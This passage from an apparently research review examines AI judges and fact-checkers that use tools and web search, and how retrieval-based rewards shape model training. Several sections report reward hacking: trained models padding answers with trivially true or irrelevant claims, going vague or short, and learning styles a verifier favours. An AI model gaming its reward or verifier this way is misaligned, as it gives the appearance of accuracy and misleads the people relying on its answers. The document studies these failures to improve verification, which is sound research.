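The large gains outside code came on tasks where a program can check the answer. One example asks for a letter written entirely in capitals that contains the letter O at least 40 times. Python counted 58 in the first letter and 60 in the second, and found lower-case text in the second. The untrained judge, working without Python, counted 23 and 20, missed the lower-case text, and preferred the second letter because it supposedly had more Os. On academic knowledge and science, where running Python doesn't supply the facts,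 the gains were 2.8 and 1.2 points. On RewardBench 2, a separate benchmark that mixes one good answer with several bad ones, TIR-Judge beat Claude Opus 4 on mathematics (84.1 per cent to 74.9) but trailed it on factual questions (64.8 to 82.7).

Some of the improvement comes from the training rather than the tool. Xu and colleagues therefore trained a second judge on the same data with code execution switched off, which gives a cleaner comparison than the one between prompts. The judge with Python did better on reasoning and instruction-following but slightly worse on chat and safety.

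Training may matter less for larger models. With a Python tool and no further training, Gemini 2.5 Flash's score rose from 75.0 to 84.0 per cent on checkable instructions and from 68.8 to 73.1 per cent on academic knowledge. But it fell from 93.4 to 90.1 per cent on RewardBench, a more general test. Xu and colleagues attribute some such losses to the model making too many tool calls and reaching the limit before it gave a verdict.

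A judge's accuracy also depends on whether it scores each answer separately or chooses between two. Many training methods, including GRPO, need separate scores. When the untrained Qwen3 judge scored answers this way on checkable instructions, adding Python lowered its accuracy from 57.4 to 34.0 per cent. Accuracy can fall below 50 per cent partly because two answers can receive the same score, which leaves no preference between them. The trained judge reached 77.8 per cent in this format. A tool that seems harmless when a judge compares two answers may still make the scores needed for training less accurate.

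### Why higher accuracy can leave shared errors in place

A tool can raise a judge's accuracy without helping it catch more of the generator's errors. Suppose a generator writes 100 answers and 20 are wrong. A closed-book judge accepts 12 of the wrong answers and rejects 8 of the right ones. With a tool, it accepts the same 12 wrong answers but rejects only 3 right ones, so its accuracy rises from 80 to 85 per cent. By the formula for joint errors, the correlation between the two models' mistakes also rises, from 0.50 to 0.63, because a larger proportion of the judge's remaining mistakes are shared with the generator.

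A rise in total accuracy can also hide correct verdicts that became wrong with tools. In the test with planted errors, correct verdicts rose from 63 to 81 out of 100. The tool system could have corrected 18 verdicts and spoiled none, or corrected 37 and spoiled 19, and only an item-by-item comparison can show which happened. All these accuracy tests also use answers written in advance, so no generator has had the chance to learn which wrong answers the judge accepts.

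*To Call or Not to Call* (Wu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compares performance with and without tools item by item, though for models that answer questions rather than judge answers. Both tasks require the model to read search results and decide what to believe, but better answers do not prove better judging. CRITIC, a 2023 system by Gou and colleagues, used tools to correct a model's answers and improved its question answering. That improvement does not show how many of the individual corrections were sound.

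Wu and colleagues asked seven models for a paragraph about each of 500 people, places, products and other entities mentioned in real ChatGPT conversations. Each model answered once from memory and once with the titles, snippets and links of up to five Google results. GPT-4o then split the answers into claims and checked them on the web. The score was the share of claims it found correct.

Search raised the average score of GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight OpenAI model, from 0.61 to 0.76. Wu and colleagues sorted the scores into low (up to 0.1), middle and high (0.9 and above) bands. With search, 44 per cent of the 350 answers that had been in the low or middle band moved up, and 32 per cent of the 150 that had been in the high band moved down. Overall, search improved 154 answers, left 290 in the same band and made 56 worse.

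The entry for "Sky Blue" was one of those that scored lower when the prompt included search results. Without them, the model described the colour from memory, and the grader accepted every claim. A name like this can refer to many things, and the search engine's ranking determines which of them appear in the results.

The 32 per cent figure probably overstates the damage. If scores vary between attempts, answers chosen because they scored very well the first time will tend to score worse the second time, whether or not search did any harm. The grader may also be unreliable. Three people reviewed its verdicts on 100 answers. Two endorsed more than 99 per cent of the verdicts and the third endorsed 92 per cent, but the third agreed with the other two about which verdicts were wrong no more often than chance would predict, so Wu and colleagues treat the check as limited. Because the grader also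 searches the web, it might accept a false claim after finding the same page the model copied it from, which would make search look more helpful than it is.

Stronger models may gain less from search. Searching every time raised the average scores of the six open-weight models by between 0.11 and 0.20, but raised the score of GPT-5.5, a 2026 OpenAI model, only from 0.85 to 0.86. GPT-5.5 may already have known most of what the searches returned, or GPT-4o's grading may have limited its score, because GPT-4o marked any claim it was unsure of as incorrect. The judges that Findeis and colleagues tested ran on GPT-4o and older models, so their 18-point gain may not indicate how much search would help a current judge.

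Even an exact tool can lower a model's accuracy if the model mishandles it. In a study by Wu and colleagues, the smallest model, Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters, called a calculator on 97 per cent of word problems with very large numbers and got 2 per cent right. When the researchers capped its calls at 20 per cent of the problems, it got 14 per cent right. On plain multiplication, where the model only has to pass the numbers to the calculator and copy the result, successful calls rarely made answers worse.

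Letting the model decide when to search did not avoid these problems. GPT-OSS-120B searched for 30 per cent of the entities and scored 0.72, less than if it had searched every time. Mistral's 24-billion-parameter model never searched, and the small Llama model always did. Picking the better of GPT-5.5's two answers for each entity in hindsight would have scored 0.94, although picking the better of two noisy scores always inflates the result. Wu and colleagues had some success with a small classifier that uses a model's internal activations to predict whether the model can answer without searching. With the classifier, GPT-OSS-120B searched for 72 per cent of the entities and scored 0.76. Predicting whether a search would help was much harder, because that also depends on what the search returns and how well the model uses it.

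## Training experiments with retrieval-grounded rewards

Several groups have trained language models on scores from retrieval-based fact-checkers. Most of the models made fewer false claims afterwards, but it is less clear how much of that improvement came from the retrieval.

### Three terms and the exploits they block

Reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer, seem to need this kind of training. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, found web support for 44.7 per cent of the claims made by DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, and 55.0 per cent of those made by DeepSeek-V3, its non-reasoning counterpart. The researchers, most of them at Meta, set out to train a reasoning model without this drop in supported claims. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the most accurate of ten reasoned answers to each prompt, then trained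 it with GRPO, using VeriScore as the fact-checker.

The original VeriScore was too slow for this kind of training. It processes an answer largely one sentence and one claim at a time, and a single check took about two minutes. Chen and colleagues sent all the sentences to the claim extractor in one batch, verified all the claims in another, and ran the Google searches in parallel. With eight copies of Llama-3.3-70B on 32 GPUs, a check took less than five seconds on average. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning*, timed serial and parallel versions of VeriScore at Baidu. The parallel version took 11 seconds per answer instead of 235, but both versions made about 33 searches.

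The Meta reward adds three terms:

R = F/(T+1) + λ·log(1+F) + μ·W.

T is the number of claims in the answer, and F is the number of those claims that the search results support. W is 1 if a language model rates the answer above one from a reference model, and 0 otherwise. An answer in the wrong format gets a reward of −1.

The first term is roughly precision, which on its own encourages short answers. The second term therefore rewards each additional supported claim, but by a smaller amount each time. A model could still score well on both terms by reciting the same accurate encyclopedia article for every question, and something close to this happened in an early experiment. Asked "Who is Leon Wildes?", the model replied that he is an immigration attorney, added that details about his work were not readily available, and then listed many correct facts about immigration law. The third term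 is meant to lower the reward for such answers.

The choice of λ can change which answer scores higher. With λ = 0.1 and natural logarithms, an answer with ten claims, all supported, scores 10/11 + 0.1 × log 11 = 0.909 + 0.240 = 1.149 before the preference term. An answer with 45 supported claims out of 50 scores 45/51 + 0.1 × log 46 = 0.882 + 0.383 = 1.265. The longer answer scores higher despite its five unsupported claims, even if the judge prefers the shorter one, because at μ = 0.1, the weight Chen and colleagues used, that preference raises the shorter answer's score only to 1.249. With λ = 0.01, the shorter answer scores higher even without the preference term, by 0.933 to 0.921.

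Chen and colleagues say they add 1 to T to prevent division by zero, but the addition also means that the first term already rewards some length. One supported claim out of one scores 0.5, while ten out of ten score 0.909.

The next table gives averages over six benchmarks. The win rate is the share of comparisons in which GPT-4o picked the trained model's answer over the original model's.

| Reward | Precision | Supported claims per answer | Unsupported claims per answer | Win rate |
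|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| Precision only | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail (λ = 0.01) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision and preference | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three (λ = 0.01) | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
| All three (λ = 0.1) | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

The model rewarded for precision and detail did best by the fact-checker's standards, but GPT-4o judged its answers the worst. Chen and colleagues read the answers and found general statements that had little to do with the question. Better searching would not have caught these statements, because they were true.

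Chen and colleagues present the model trained on precision and preference, with the detail term switched off (λ = 0), as their main result. Its precision is 23.1 points above the original model's, but 10.9 of those points came from the fine-tuning before GRPO. They also tried direct preference optimisation (DPO), in which the fact-checker ranks pairs of answers once, before training, and the generator learns to favour the higher-ranked ones. DPO reached a precision of 67.8 per cent, almost the same as the main model's, but a win rate of only 37.8 per cent. The online reward's main advantage over DPO was answers that people might want to read, and much of that advantage came from the closed-book preference judge.

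A bonus for detail can also help. Li and colleagues trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model with FActScore as the only reward, then tested it on LongFact, a set of questions that call for long answers. A judge preferred its answers to the starting model's in 29.6 per cent of comparisons. Adding a bonus for the number of claims raised this win rate to 70.3 per cent but lowered the model's FActScore from 57.6 to 53.9. The two groups started from different models, so the right weight for detail probably has to be found again for each model.

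### One mark for the whole answer

Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025), a separate team at the University of Washington, the Allen Institute for AI and Carnegie Mellon, used a reward with no partial credit in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*. An answer gets 1 if nothing in it contradicts the retrieved evidence, and 0 otherwise. They call this a binary retrieval-augmented reward (Binary RAR).

Their prompts come from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with OpenAI models. Before training, they searched Google using the reply recorded for each prompt and saved up to ten web pages, discarding prompts with fewer than three. During training, a keyword-based retriever selects the eight passages from those pages that best match the generator's answer. Qwen3-32B then processes the prompt, the passages and the whole answer in one pass and checks for a contradiction. Because it doesn't split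 the answer into claims, checking runs two to four times as fast as with VeriScore.

The table shows the results for Qwen3-8B, a reasoning model from Alibaba. The long-form figure is the share of claims that a separate fact-checker marked as incorrect, averaged over biographies and a broader set of entities. The short-form figure is the share of questions the model answered wrongly when it was allowed to say it didn't know. AlpacaEval measures how often a judge prefers a model's answers on general requests, adjusted for length.

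| Reward | Long-form hallucination | Short-form hallucination | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 61.9% | 60.6% | 54.7% |
| Closed-book quality judge | 65.4% | 58.4% | 55.0% |
| VeriScore | 40.6% | 42.3% | 42.2% |
| Binary RAR | 37.5% | 27.6% | 53.9% |

On long answers, Binary RAR's lead over VeriScore is small and comes almost entirely from the biographies. On the broader set the two are level, at 29.2 and 29.5 per cent. The VeriScore run was half as long, because Chen and colleagues stopped it at about 1,000 steps to protect the model's general abilities. The model still lost 12.5 points on AlpacaEval, compared with 0.8 for Binary RAR. Its answers had shifted towards high-level descriptions and trivially true statements, much like those of Meta's model without the preference term.

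Chen and colleagues then changed one part of the design at a time. When they turned VeriScore into a yes-or-no reward with a threshold of 0.5, the model still traded quality for a style that scored well. When they rewarded the share of claims that the evidence did not contradict, the model wrote true but less relevant statements. When they kept the whole-answer check but had the verifier rate answers from 0 to 10, the model learned which styles the verifier rated highly. Only a yes-or-no verdict on the whole answer avoided these problems.

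After training, the model's biographies averaged 13.6 claims, down from 30.0, but the number of correct claims barely changed, from 8.8 to 8.6. Errors per biography therefore fell from about 21 to 5. On PopQA, a set of short questions about well-known and obscure subjects, the trained model declined to answer 55 per cent of the time. Wrong answers fell from 71 to 27 per cent of all questions, while correct answers fell only from about 20 to 18 per cent, based on the accuracies that Chen and colleagues report.

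### Short answers under a binary reward

An all-or-nothing reward strongly favours short answers. If each claim independently has a 95 per cent chance of being right, an answer with 14 claims is free of errors 49 per cent of the time, and one with 30 claims 21 per cent of the time. In Binary RAR, only the KL penalty counteracts this. It is the part of GRPO that penalises drift from the original model, and a coefficient β sets its strength. In one set of runs with β at 0.001, the model produced brief, uninformative answers and its AlpacaEval score dropped. This did not happen at 0.003. Yet Chen and colleagues also list 0.001 for their main Qwen3-8B run, where quality held up, so the safe value of β may depend on the model or on when training stops. They stopped any run in which a general benchmark fell by more than 10 per cent.

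The version of *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* presented at the ICML conference in 2026 adds a theoretical result. It holds that the method lowers the probability of answers with errors and leaves the distribution of error-free answers as it was. The objective itself explains why. Training tries to maximise the average reward minus β times the drift, and the ideal solution is

π*(y) ∝ π₀(y) × exp(r(y)/β),

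where π₀(y) is the original model's probability of writing answer y and r(y) is the reward. Every answer with a reward of 1 is multiplied by the same factor, so these answers keep their proportions to one another.

A plain-language summary published with the conference version goes further and states that models can't cheat by being vaguer or shorter. The formula doesn't support that. Suppose the original model writes short answers 10 per cent of the time and long ones 90 per cent, and that 80 per cent of the short answers pass the check but only 10 per cent of the long ones do. Once training has removed every answer that fails, short answers make up 0.08/(0.08 + 0.09), or 47 per cent, of what remains. The passing answers keep the same probabilities relative to one another, but the model is nearly five times as likely as before to give a short answer.

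The formula gives a shared error, meaning a wrong answer that the verifier accepts, the same factor as a right answer. Training therefore removes errors that the passages contradict but leaves those they don't address, much as in the earlier example of a verifier with a search engine. Real training stops well before the ideal solution, so the formula gives limits on the effect of training rather than predictions of it.

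### Is it the retrieval that helps?

Qwen3-8B's hallucination rate rose slightly, to 65.4 per cent, after training on the closed-book quality judge and fell to 37.5 per cent after training on Binary RAR. This gap doesn't isolate the effect of retrieval, because the two rewards also measured different things. The closed-book judge rated overall quality from 0 to 10, and factual accuracy had only a small effect on the rating. In one example, correcting an answer's factual error raised its rating by 0.1. A cleaner test would be to ask the same Qwen3-32B the same yes-or-no question about errors without giving it the passages, but Chen and colleagues don't report such a run.

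In *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality*, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) scored answers for truth in two ways and trained Llama models with DPO on the rankings from each. The first method used FActScore, which checks claims against Wikipedia. The second used no documents. GPT-3.5 turned each claim into a question, such as when the cellist Yo-Yo Ma was born, and Llama-1-7B answered it 20 times. The score was the share of answers that gave the most common response, so if 70 per cent gave 1955 and 30 per cent gave 1953, the score was 0.7. The 2024 conference version reports average results per answer for Llama-2-7B.

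| Training | Biographies: right / wrong claims | Medical answers: right / wrong claims |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned, no factuality ranking | 13.5 / 6.5 | 10.7 / 6.2 |
| Ranked by the model's confidence | 11.7 / 3.5 | 12.9 / 5.3 |
| Ranked with Wikipedia | 19.3 / 2.8 | 13.3 / 3.0 |

Training with confidence-based rewards alone reduced wrong claims in the biographies by nearly half, while training with Wikipedia-based rewards reduced them by 57 per cent. On medical questions, the reductions were 15 and 52 per cent. With Llama-1, which supplied its own confidence scores, the two methods reached 82 and 81 per cent precision on biographies, but the confidence-trained model produced a third fewer correct facts.

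The test design favours Wikipedia, because Tian and colleagues measured success with FActScore, which had also produced the winning rankings, and chose only people and illnesses with Wikipedia pages. The advantage shrank when they started from Llama-2-Chat, a model already trained on human preferences. Its precision on biographies rose from 77 per cent to 82 with rankings based on Wikipedia, and to just under 80 with rankings based on the model's own confidence.

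A newer comparison by Li and colleagues, using a Qwen2.5 model with 14 billion parameters, had mixed results. When training started from the base model, a method that relies on the model's own estimate of whether its claims are true gave higher precision than a FActScore reward on three of four benchmarks, but it did so by making very few claims. On LongFact, its recall, the number of supported claims relative to a target of 64, fell from 0.61 to 0.23, and a judge preferred its answers to the original model's only 9 per cent of the time. With the FActScore reward, recall was 0.63 and the judge preferred the trained model's answers 55 per cent of the time. When training started from a fine-tuned model, FActScore beat Intuitor, another confidence-based method, on all four measures of precision, by 0.6 to 6.7 points, but its answers won fewer comparisons. Both confidence-based methods have other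 features of their own, so the source of the reward may not be the only difference.

These results may mean that a factual reward mostly teaches a model to leave things out. Binary RAR did not give Qwen3-8B new knowledge. When required to answer every PopQA question, the model got 20.6 per cent right, compared with 20.2 per cent before training. It had learned to withhold answers that were likely to be wrong. A confidence-based reward can also teach some of this, because a model's answers vary more when it is unsure. An outside source is needed for the errors that a model repeats with confidence, which are also the errors that a closed-book judge trained on similar text is most likely to share. If this interpretation is right, the experiments could show large drops in hallucination even if training removed few of these shared errors. The proportion removed is unknown because none of the experiments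 grouped errors by the generator's confidence.

### A weaker result elsewhere

Researchers at Peking University and Microsoft tested both rewards again in *Only Say What You Know*, as baselines for their own method. They scored the results by F1@K, averaged over five benchmarks.

| Generator | Before training | VeriScore reward | Binary RAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 60.6 | 59.9 | 59.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 65.6 | 65.2 | 65.8 |
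| Qwen3-14B | 67.5 | 69.2 | 68.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 61.5 | 68.0 | 68.1 |

Llama gained about six and a half points from either reward, but the two smaller Qwen models gained almost nothing. The measure could be part of the reason, since F1@K stays level when a model makes fewer errors but also offers fewer facts, but this doesn't explain the biography results. If Qwen3-8B keeps its 8.6 correct claims and drops most of the wrong ones, as Chen and colleagues found, its F1@K should rise from about 0.35 to 0.51 with a target of 20 claims. In the new run, its biography score rose only from 39.90 to 40.05. Different prompts or shorter training could account for this, and people rarely tune a rival method as carefully as its inventors did. Still, the evidence for such a large effect on Qwen3-8B now comes from only one group's experiment.

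*Only Say What You Know* also reports that letting Qwen3-8B read retrieved documents while writing, without any factual training, raised its biography score from 39.9 to 84.4. A reward based on retrieval, by contrast, can only help a model choose among things it already partly knows. Documents helped much less on a more general set of information requests, raising the score from 71.2 to 73.2.

### What the verifiers let through

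Binary RAR passes any claim that the evidence doesn't address, whereas VeriScore fails such claims. Qwen3-32B is explicitly instructed to accept information missing from the documents as long as it contradicts nothing in them. Under Binary RAR, an invented birthplace for a little-known chemist therefore earns the full reward unless one of the eight passages gives the real one. Saving the pages in advance makes such gaps more likely, because the searches were based on a different answer from the one being graded. If the generator mentions another episode in the chemist's life, the saved pages may not cover it.

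This leniency did not inflate the reported results, since the final test counted claims as wrong unless the retrieved text supported them. The test also used OpenAI models instead of Qwen to extract and check the claims. Qwen3-32B had been judging smaller models from its own family, and models from one developer tend to make the same errors. Retrieved passages help the verifier catch a shared error when they plainly contradict the claim. They help less when the verifier has to decide whether a statement is a reasonable inference or harmless background, both of which its instructions allow. A verifier with the same mistaken belief as the generator may then accept the statement as reasonable.

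Meta's experiment also used a verifier from the same model family as the generator, with Llama-3.3-70B checking Llama-3.1-8B, and its test resembled its reward more closely. Chen and colleagues measured precision with the original VeriScore models, one of them built on Llama 3, which again used Google results. Using different models for the test guards against a generator that has only learned the quirks of its verifier. But a falsehood repeated on many web pages can still earn a reward during training and then count as a correct claim in the test.

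## Experiments on how verifiers search and read evidence

A verifier with a search engine can still miss an error if the answer it starts with shapes its search. That answer may come from its training or from the claim it is checking, and it can affect the query the verifier writes, the results it opens and how it reads them. A mistake at any of these steps can leave in place an error that the verifier shares with the claim, even when a page online would correct it.

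### One claim, three queries

Suppose a museum page lists Bruges as the birthplace of Odile Verstraeck, the invented chemist, while a few family-history pages repeat the false claim that she was born in Ghent.

| Query | Pages likely to rank high | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| "Odile Verstraeck was born in Ghent" | Pages containing the word "Ghent" | The verifier sees only pages that repeat the error |
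| "Odile Verstraeck birthplace" | Pages about her life, giving either city | The verdict depends on which page it opens and trusts |
| "Odile Verstraeck not born in Ghent" | Pages disputing Ghent, if any exist | A keyword engine may ignore "not" and return the same pages as the first query |

VeriScore uses the first kind of query. In *LLMpedia*, Saeed and Razniewski (2026) had language models write encyclopedia articles from memory, then searched for evidence using only the subject's name, so that an article could not influence the evidence used to check it. But a general page about a chemist may leave out the detail being checked.

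*(Fact) Check Your Bias* (2025) tested the effect of query bias on a fact-checking system built on Llama 3.1. About half of the documents retrieved with slanted prompts were unique to one slant, but the verdicts shifted by only 0 to 4 per cent. The paper concludes that verdicts are robust to changes in the evidence. The verdicts may also have been stable because Llama relied on memory, since it could reach a verdict on about half of the claims without any documents. A verifier that relies on memory would be hard to influence with search results, even when they could correct its mistakes.

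### The order of the results

Xiao and Yu (2026), two researchers at Amazon Web Services, ran the most detailed experiments on search. For *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, they built 1,000 small invented worlds, each with a question and 19 to 29 documents of about 17 words. The names and facts were new, so models could not answer from memory. Hidden labels recorded which answer each document supported. Ten models searched the documents by keyword, saw titles and short snippets for up to three results at a time, and chose which documents to open in full.

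One question asks who directed the fictional Stellenbrook Symposium in 2003. Three documents name Ines Ashdown, the designated correct answer, and two name Maren Morrow. The first page of results always contains one document naming Ashdown, one naming Morrow and one irrelevant document. The experiment swaps the order of the two relevant documents.

Putting the misleading document first raised the share of wrong answers in nine of the ten models, by between 7.6 percentage points for GLM-5 and 66 for MiniMax M2.5. The tenth, Claude Fable 5, had too many missing responses to establish even the direction of the effect. When Xiao and Yu removed the search step and put the full text of all five relevant documents in the prompt, they detected an order effect only in Qwen3-Next, of 7.5 points.

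Xiao and Yu caution that the two versions are not matched in difficulty. In the search version, a model had three tool calls, enough for one search and two documents, so it could end up with one document on each side and little reason to prefer either. In the other version, it had all five documents and could see that three supported Ashdown and two supported Morrow. Declining to choose is a sensible response to evenly split evidence. GLM-5 did so in 89 per cent of the search trials, compared with 3 per cent for Claude Opus 5.

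The models also failed at different steps. When the misleading document came first, Opus 5 opened a document supporting the right answer in only 58 of 200 trials. It never gave the wrong name in those 58 trials, but gave it in 43 per cent of the other 142. GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, opened a supporting document in 193 trials but still gave the wrong name in 69 per cent of those. Making Opus 5 open more pages might therefore help, but Sol usually had the evidence already.

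Fruitless searches can also make a model's later searches less likely to find useful documents. Xiao and Yu gave models a record of ten fruitless steps, then checked whether any later search returned mostly useful documents. For Qwen3-Next this happened in 23.5 per cent of trials, compared with 87 per cent after an equally long record of neutral searches. Seven other models had smaller drops, of 3.6 to 17.4 points, and MiniMax had none. Describing the work as someone else's rather than the model's own made no detectable difference.

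### Starting from a wrong hypothesis

Another of Xiao and Yu's experiments is closer to a verifier's job. The user asks a question, suggests a wrong answer, admits to being unsure and asks the model to check. Three documents support the wrong answer and three support the right one, which comes from first-hand records made at the time.

The next table shows the six models whose accuracy fell detectably. The value before each arrow is from trials with no suggested answer, and the value after it is from trials with a wrong suggested answer. "Counter-evidence" means any document supporting the right answer.

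| Model | Accuracy lost (points) | Search returned counter-evidence | Model opened it | Wrong answer after opening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 43.5 | 76.0% → 20.5% | 75.5% → 20.5% | 19% → 12% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 42.0 | 75.5% → 34.5% | 75.5% → 33.0% | 1% → 0% |
| Qwen3-Next | 34.0 | 75.5% → 66.0% | 58.0% → 25.5% | 2% → 6% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 21.5 | 75.5% → 75.0% | 74.5% → 67.5% | 23% → 45% |
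| GLM-5 | 21.2 | 75.5% → 75.3% | 75.5% → 73.7% | 1% → 25% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15.2 | 75.3% → 75.4% | 75.3% → 74.4% | 5% → 18% |

Luna and Sol mostly failed to find the counter-evidence, while Qwen3-Next often had it in its search results but did not open it. GLM-5 and Haiku opened it almost as often as before but still gave the wrong answer. MiniMax opened it somewhat less often and misjudged it much more often. Claude Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 and Opus 5 had no detectable loss of accuracy. Xiao and Yu excluded Fable 5 because it returned many empty responses.

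Without a suggestion, Luna opened counter-evidence and avoided the wrong answer in 61 per cent of trials (0.755 × 0.81). With a wrong suggestion, this fell to 18 per cent (0.205 × 0.88). This 43-point drop accounts for nearly all of the measured loss.

Coverage therefore depends on the verifier's queries as well as on the search engine. With Luna's 20.5 per cent coverage and 12 per cent misreading, the false acceptance rate in the earlier example of a verifier with search rises from 0.245 to 0.205 × 0.12 + 0.795 × 0.7 = 0.58, not far below the 0.70 of a verifier with no tool. Luna's figures come from tiny document collections, so 0.58 illustrates how low coverage and misreading raise the rate but does not predict the rate for a deployed verifier.

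Luna's queries help to explain its failure. When the user suggested a name, it appeared in 79 per cent of Luna's queries, compared with 14 per cent when nobody had suggested it. A keyword search engine then ranks documents containing that name higher, and most of those documents support it. Luna may have been looking for confirmation, or it may have just copied the name from the question. Xiao and Yu can't tell which. A search engine that matches meaning rather than words might return a better mix of documents.

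Luna also gained 30.5 points of accuracy when the user suggested the right answer. A judge that tends to confirm whatever it receives would show this pattern, but the experiment can't distinguish confirmation bias from deference to the user or trust in what the user knows. When models had to state their own initial hypothesis instead, the effects were smaller and less consistent. The models were also answering questions rather than checking claims, and a verifier told that another model wrote the claim might defer to it less.

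### Instructions to look for counter-evidence

One remedy is to tell the verifier to search for evidence against its leading hypothesis. Xiao and Yu tested this on six models that had received a wrong suggestion. Sol's accuracy rose 40 points, recovering nearly everything it had lost, and Luna's rose 30. The share of trials in which each of these two models opened counter-evidence rose by a similar amount.

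That link did not hold in the models that had trouble with the reading. GLM-5 gained 30.1 points although it opened counter-evidence only 1.5 points more often. The gain is larger than the 21.2 points that GLM-5 had lost because of the wrong suggestion, so the instruction did more than undo the suggestion's effect. It may have led GLM-5 to choose an answer more often, since the model had not chosen one in 22 per cent of these trials. MiniMax opened counter-evidence 7 points more often and became 10.5 points less accurate. Telling it to open a source for each candidate answer lowered its accuracy by 12.5 points. Xiao and Yu describe these tests as exploratory, and the tests don't establish why MiniMax became less accurate.

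Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Failing to Falsify*, studied the same remedy in a game from a 1960 psychology experiment. The player sees three numbers that fit a hidden rule, guesses the rule, and proposes new triples to test. In the original experiment, the numbers were 2, 4 and 6, and the rule allowed any increasing sequence. A player who guesses "even numbers rising by two" and tests 8, 10, 12 is told that they fit, and keeps the wrong guess. If the player tests 1, 2, 3, which breaks the guessed rule, learning that these numbers also fit shows that the guess is wrong.

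Jhaveri and colleagues gave language models 45 rounds of this game and compared two instructions developed for people. Under the first, the model has to pick a property of its last triple and test the opposite. Under the second, it has to work out two complementary rules, one for the triples that fit and one for those that don't. In six models that reason at length before answering, the average success rate rose from 42 to 56 per cent. The five models run without such reasoning averaged 19 per cent, which rose to 25 with the first instruction but fell to 13 with the second.

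Models can also improve at this game without testing more against their own guesses. When the researchers switched on long reasoning in three Qwen3 models, success rose by 8 to 15 points even though a smaller share of the models' tests went against their guesses. A test that fits the guess can also show that it is wrong if the true rule is narrower. The game always gives truthful answers, but a web search for a refutation of a true claim may find a page that wrongly disputes it. A verifier with this instruction could therefore reject more right answers. Neither experiment measured this effect on true claims.

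*Standing on the Shoulders of Giants* (2026) already applies this idea in a fact-checking agent. It gives the agent written guidance from human experts, including a mandatory search for counter-evidence and a check for bias before the verdict. Xiao and Yu's results with MiniMax are a reason to test such a rule separately on each model that will follow it.

### When memory and evidence disagree

Xiao and Yu's invented worlds exclude what models remember from training, which is probably where many shared errors begin. A verifier that learned "Ghent" in training might open the museum page and still reject the answer given there.

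Xie and colleagues (2024), as summarised by Xiao and Yu, found that models readily accept coherent outside evidence but favour evidence that matches their memory. A study from the same year using ConflictBank, a dataset of 533,000 pairs of claims and evidence, reached much the same conclusion, according to *MillStone* (2025). It also found that plausible conflicts close to what a model already knew confused it more than outright factual errors did. Larger models were more susceptible to conflicts than smaller ones from the same family, so a larger verifier is not an obvious remedy.

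*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), drawing on earlier studies, reports that models rely on memory for well-known facts and defer to the supplied text when their confidence is low. This would make it harder for a verifier to catch errors it shares with the generator. It would follow the evidence about an obscure chemist but resist evidence against a popular misconception, which the generator probably holds as well. The earlier experiment with false reference answers fits this account, since judges had trouble mainly when the reference disagreed with their own answer.

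Ordinary fact-checking benchmarks would not reveal the problem. They pair each claim with clean, correct evidence and usually score only the final verdict, as *Diagnosing LLM Arbitration Behavior over Pre-evidence Epistemic States in RAG-based Fact-Checking* (2026) points out. The paper's test, PAVE, first establishes a verifier's knowledge without evidence, then examines how it handles conflicting evidence. The first step requires care. For a similar purpose, *Task Matters* (2025) tests a model on several candidate answers and treats one as the model's own only if the model accepts that answer and no other.

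*The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak of the company Hosho, 2026) tested three judges on the same claims with and without the source text. On LLM-AggreFact, a collection of claims labelled as supported or unsupported, the source raised the judges' balanced accuracy from 0.565–0.587 to 0.775–0.795. Balanced accuracy is the average of a judge's accuracy on supported claims and on unsupported claims, and guessing scores 0.5. Providing the source made a much bigger difference than the choice of judge, even though one judge cost at least ten times as much as the cheapest. But even with the right source in the prompt, the judges' average error rate was more than 20 per cent, compared with the 5 per cent misreading rate assumed in the earlier example.

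Kumar and colleagues also placed the source among ten irrelevant documents, which lowered the share of real errors that the judges found by 2 to 5 percentage points. When the source was cut to its most relevant 11 per cent, the judges still found 98 per cent of the errors they had found with the full text. Retrieving a few passages therefore misses few additional errors, provided that the retriever picks the right ones.

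### Refuted or not mentioned

A verifier must also distinguish evidence against a claim from evidence that doesn't address it. If the only relevant fact on the museum page is that Verstraeck worked in Brussels, the page neither supports nor refutes the claim that Verstraeck was born in Ghent. When Kumar and colleagues gave a judge a plausible but wrong document, its false complaints rose from 12.4 to 20.9 per error-free answer.

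Saeed and Razniewski allowed their judge, GPT-4.1-nano, to mark a claim as refuted only if the evidence contained a statement incompatible with it. The prompt included three worked examples, and a program changed a refuted verdict to "insufficient" if the judge's explanation contained a phrase such as "does not mention". The program changed 2.3 per cent of the refuted verdicts. By design, the rule misses errors that only an omission reveals.

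A person then reviewed 99 of the judge's verdicts based on Wikipedia, 33 of each kind. The reviewer agreed with 93.9 per cent of the insufficient-evidence verdicts, 87.9 per cent of the supported verdicts and 81.8 per cent of the refuted ones. In a smaller sample based on other websites, the reviewer agreed with only seven of ten refuted verdicts.

Saeed and Razniewski's Wikipedia figures are not quite consistent. They report 81.8 per cent agreement on "refuted" verdicts, which means that the reviewer confirmed 27 of them, but they also report that the reviewer classed only 24 of the 99 claims as refuted. If 24 is right, agreement was at most 73 per cent. Either way, "refuted" was the judge's least reliable verdict, even with a strict rule and examples.

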